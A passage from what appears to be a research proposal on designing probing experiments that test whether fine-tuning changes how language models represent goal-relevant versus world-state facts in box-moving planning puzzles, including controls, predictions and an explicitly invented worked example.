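Each model would read a puzzle followed by the first few actions of a correct plan, and the researchers would record its hidden states just before the next action. If the models followed their own plans, a weak one might begin by picking up the coin. Its later hidden states would come from situations a better model never reaches, so a difference in probe scores could reflect the situations rather than the models.

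Every copy should get each puzzle both with and without two solved examples, because Li and colleagues gave examples only to their untuned models. The copies should also run at the same numerical precision. Li and colleagues used 8-bit quantization, which saves memory by rounding a model's weights but slightly changes its hidden states.

The best layer to probe may differ between a base model and its copies. Gupta and colleagues found that the signal for misleading cues was strongest 55% to 74% of the way through the network in all five instruct models, but peaked later in Qwen's base model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that hidden states in the last fifth of the network collapse into far fewer dimensions, in base and SFT models alike. A fact that is hard to read there may be easier a few layers earlier. The researchers should probe about eight evenly spaced layers,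 use one set of puzzles to choose the best layer for each fact and model, and report that layer's score on another set.

They would read the last token before the next action and the tokens that name the objects. At an object's first mention, the right answer is where the object started. For an object that has since moved, they would use its latest mention in the list of actions.

Fine-tuning each copy three times, with a different random seed each time, would show how much chance affects fine-tuning, but not how much it affects pre-training. To measure the effect on pre-training, researchers can use a set of GPT-2 models listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). A Stanford team trained five models at each of two sizes on the same text, changing only the seed. These models may be able to solve only the simplest puzzles. A university lab could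 also pre-train the smallest Olmicro several times, since Ai2 reports that each run takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine.

### The measure and its predictions

The goal–world gap of a base model, G_base, is the measure of its innate preference. The effect of fine-tuning is the change in that gap:

ΔG = G_tuned − G_base = (goal_tuned − goal_base) + (world_base − world_tuned)

Here "goal" and "world" are mean recovery rates for the two kinds of fact at the last token. The gap can grow because goal facts become easier to recover or because world facts become harder, so the change in each rate should be reported separately. If ΔG is clearly negative in the unrelated copy, fine-tuning has weakened the base model's leaning.

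Probes at the last token can't distinguish all four possible effects of fine-tuning, so the test also needs the probes at the object mentions and a measure of relearning. To measure relearning, the researchers would train each model on direct questions about a fact, such as which container holds the coin, and count the steps it needs to reach 90% accuracy. The base model is the reference for fast learning. For slow learning, they could use an early checkpoint of the same base model, which takes less compute than training controls as Jain and colleagues did, although the checkpoint will be worse at everything else too.

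These are the predictions for a fact that the base model represents:

| Effect of fine-tuning | Probe at the last token | Probe at the object mentions | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | falls | falls | about as slow as the early checkpoint |
| Failure to carry forward | falls | hardly changes | about as fast as the base model |
| Overlay | hardly changes in the middle layers, may fall near the output | hardly changes | very fast; deleting a few components may be enough |
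| Strengthening | rises, and the base model's own probe still works | stays the same or rises | at least as fast as the base model |

For probes alone, an overlay looks much like no effect at all, so the researchers should also check whether the model's answers have changed.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the test gave these results for one base model. All the numbers are made up.

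| Measurement | Base | Planning copy | Unrelated copy | Early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal facts, last token | 31 | 84 | 29 | – |
| World facts, last token | 19 | 13 | 18 | – |
| Goal–world gap | 12 | 71 | 11 | – |
| Object locations, object mentions | 90 | 88 | 89 | – |
| Steps to relearn object locations | 200 | 240 | 210 | 2,000 |

The base model has a gap of 12 points, a modest leaning towards goal facts. The gap is 11 in the unrelated copy, so fine-tuning in itself didn't remove this leaning. In the planning copy, the gap grew by 59 points, 53 because goal facts became easier to read and 6 because world facts became harder to read.

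The planning copy has mostly stopped carrying the locations forward, which explains that loss of 6 points, but it hasn't erased them. It still represents them at the object mentions and relearns to answer questions about them in 240 steps, close to the base model's 200 and far fewer than the early checkpoint's 2,000. To find out whether the rise in goal facts comes from strengthening an existing representation, the researchers would apply the base model's probes unchanged to the planning copy. A score of 65 would mean that much of the old representation had survived in a stronger form, while a score of 10 would mean that the copy had probably acquired a new one.

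If the unrelated copy's goal score instead fell to 20 while its world score stayed at 18, the gap would shrink to 2, and the preference would have washed out. If the planning copy's score at the object mentions fell to 35 and relearning took 1,700 steps, that copy would have lost the locations themselves. If models that differ only in their pre-training seed had gaps ranging from −5 to 20, we could infer little from a gap of 12 in one of them about what pre-training normally produces.

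### When the base model can't do the task

A base model that can't plan has no next object to represent. If it scores 3 on goal facts and 2 on world facts, the gap of 1 doesn't mean that it has no preference between them, and a large rise in the gap after fine-tuning could come entirely from learning the task. For this reason, Li and colleagues didn't probe the untuned Phi-3-medium on COOK, where it did not do significantly better than a random baseline.

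The best remedy is to make the puzzles easier until the base model succeeds, for instance by using two containers and two-action plans. The standard for success can also be lower than in the original study. The test supplies the earlier actions, so a model that rarely completes a whole plan may still pass, because it only has to get the next action right. Researchers can check this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each possible action.

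The researchers could also use checkpoints to plot the goal–world gap against next-action accuracy throughout pre-training. If the gap appears when the model begins to choose well, it is probably part of how the model does the task. A gap that appears much earlier would look more like a general preference.

Analysing only the puzzles that the base model gets right will tend to select easy ones. If researchers do this, they have to use the same puzzles for the fine-tuned copies. Gupta and colleagues took labels from a tuned model, but that isn't necessary here because the puzzle determines the right answer.

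Some base models will fail even the simplest puzzles, which makes their gaps uninterpretable. Probes at the object mentions can still show whether fine-tuning erases the information about locations that those models encode.

### Prompts that suit one model better

The planning copy was trained on 10,000 box puzzles in this prompt format, while the base model may never have been trained on anything like it. Part of any difference between them could come from familiarity with the format.

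An unfamiliar format can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained an unfinished base model on conversations with and without the special markers that chat models use. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 0 after training with the markers, 49.4 without them, and 46.0 with the same chat layout in ordinary text. The model trained with the markers had begun to write them in its answers, and the team thinks the score dropped mainly because the scoring program couldn't read those answers.

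The prompts should therefore be plain text without special markers, in several wordings. To help measure the effect of familiarity, the researchers could train another copy of the base model on the same box prompts but have it repeat only the first sentence of each, so that it learns the format without learning to plan. If this copy's gap were close to the base model's, familiarity alone would explain little. This control is imperfect because a model that only has to repeat one sentence may also learn to ignore the rest of the prompt.

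### Wider hidden states

Hidden states in Pythia range from 512 numbers in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest. Li and colleagues used probes with a middle layer of 8,600 units. The first layer of such a probe would have about 4.4 million weights for the smallest model and 44 million for the largest, so the larger model's probe could score higher partly because it has more weights.

A base model and its copies have the same width, so differences in width don't affect ΔG within one model. They do matter when researchers compare innate preferences across model sizes. Researchers can project every hidden state onto the same number of random directions, such as 512, before training the probes. This discards some information from the wider models, so they should report scores with and without the projection. A random-label control at each size would also help.

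### Size and data change together

In most model families, the larger models were also trained on more text. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* reports training totals that rise with each increase in model size, and Olmicro's largest model was pre-trained on twelve times as much text as its smallest. A larger gap in a larger model could therefore come from its size or from the extra text. Pythia avoids this problem because its models were all trained on the same amount of text.

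For the other families, researchers might compare the models at checkpoints where they have been trained on the same amount of text. The smaller model may then be at the end of its training while the larger one is still in the middle, with a higher learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the learning rate strongly influences how well a model performs. To monitor their 32-billion-parameter model during pre-training, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. Averaging checkpoints this way would make the comparison fairer, though not exact.

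Researchers could study the effect of training data at a fixed model size by comparing Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses them because Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

Resuming pre-training with different text is a stronger test. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues went back to earlier Pythia checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the bias on their chosen test. Someone could do the same with recipes, instructions and other text about reaching goals, removing it from one run and adding more of it to another. If the two resulting base models differed in their goal–world gap, the text would have caused the difference.

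### How untouched a base model is

Developers now put instruction-like text into pre-training itself, as Qwen's unusual base model suggests. Olmo 3, for example, goes through a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens after its main pre-training. About 6% of the text in this stage is instruction data and about 8% is step-by-step reasoning written by other models. The developers label more than half of all the text in this stage as synthetic. The next stage, which teaches the model to handle long documents, draws two-thirds of its text from the same mixture.

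Including instruction data and reasoning text in mid-training affects what the model can do. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without this text, keeping the total amount of data the same. The average score on their benchmarks was 50.7 with it and 48.8 without it. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the scores were 48.7 and 43.1.

Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every stage, so researchers can test one from the end of the main pre-training, before the developers deliberately added instruction data. Measuring the gap before and after mid-training would also show how much of an apparently innate preference arises during that stage. Even the earlier checkpoint may have learned from chatbot text, since people post it on the web. Pythia is less exposed to this problem because its training text comes from the Pile, a collection published in 2020, before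 ChatGPT existed.

### Facts that a model carries but doesn't use

As with any result from probes, a base model could have a large goal–world gap and still choose its actions in some other way.

To test this directly with the paired puzzles, the researchers would run the model on the original puzzle and replace its hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time, with the state from the variant where a different object comes next. If the model then favours the other object, something in the hidden state at that layer affects its choice. To link the effect to the probe, they would replace only the part of the state that lies along the directions the probe reads, and compare the result with a replacement of the same size in random directions.

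The case with the moved coin is another control, because swapping in its hidden state shouldn't change the next action. The researchers should run all of these swaps in the base model as well as in its copies, because fine-tuning might strengthen the link between a fact and the output without making the fact easier to read. The goal–world gap wouldn't show that.

### Beyond the boxes

Li and colleagues describe their task, which uses rows of boxes, as simple and artificial compared with real uses of language. They say suitable realistic datasets are lacking because this kind of probing needs a simulator that can track how each action changes the world.

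Computer programs are a good second choice. A computer can track exactly how a program's variables change, and base models' training data includes a lot of code. The goal fact could be the value that the next line uses, and the world facts could be the values of variables that line doesn't use. If base models showed the same gap on programs, the gap would be less likely to come from some peculiarity of the boxes.

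It would also help to fine-tune another copy to list the contents of every container, so that training rewards world facts instead of goal facts. If the gap in how easily the two can be read shrank or reversed, the preference would depend heavily on what the fine-tuning data requires. If goal facts stayed much easier to read even in a model that no longer had to plan, the base model's preference would be hard to train away. Either result could still depend on the LoRA training being light, so the researchers should repeat at least one comparison with more examples, updating every weight.
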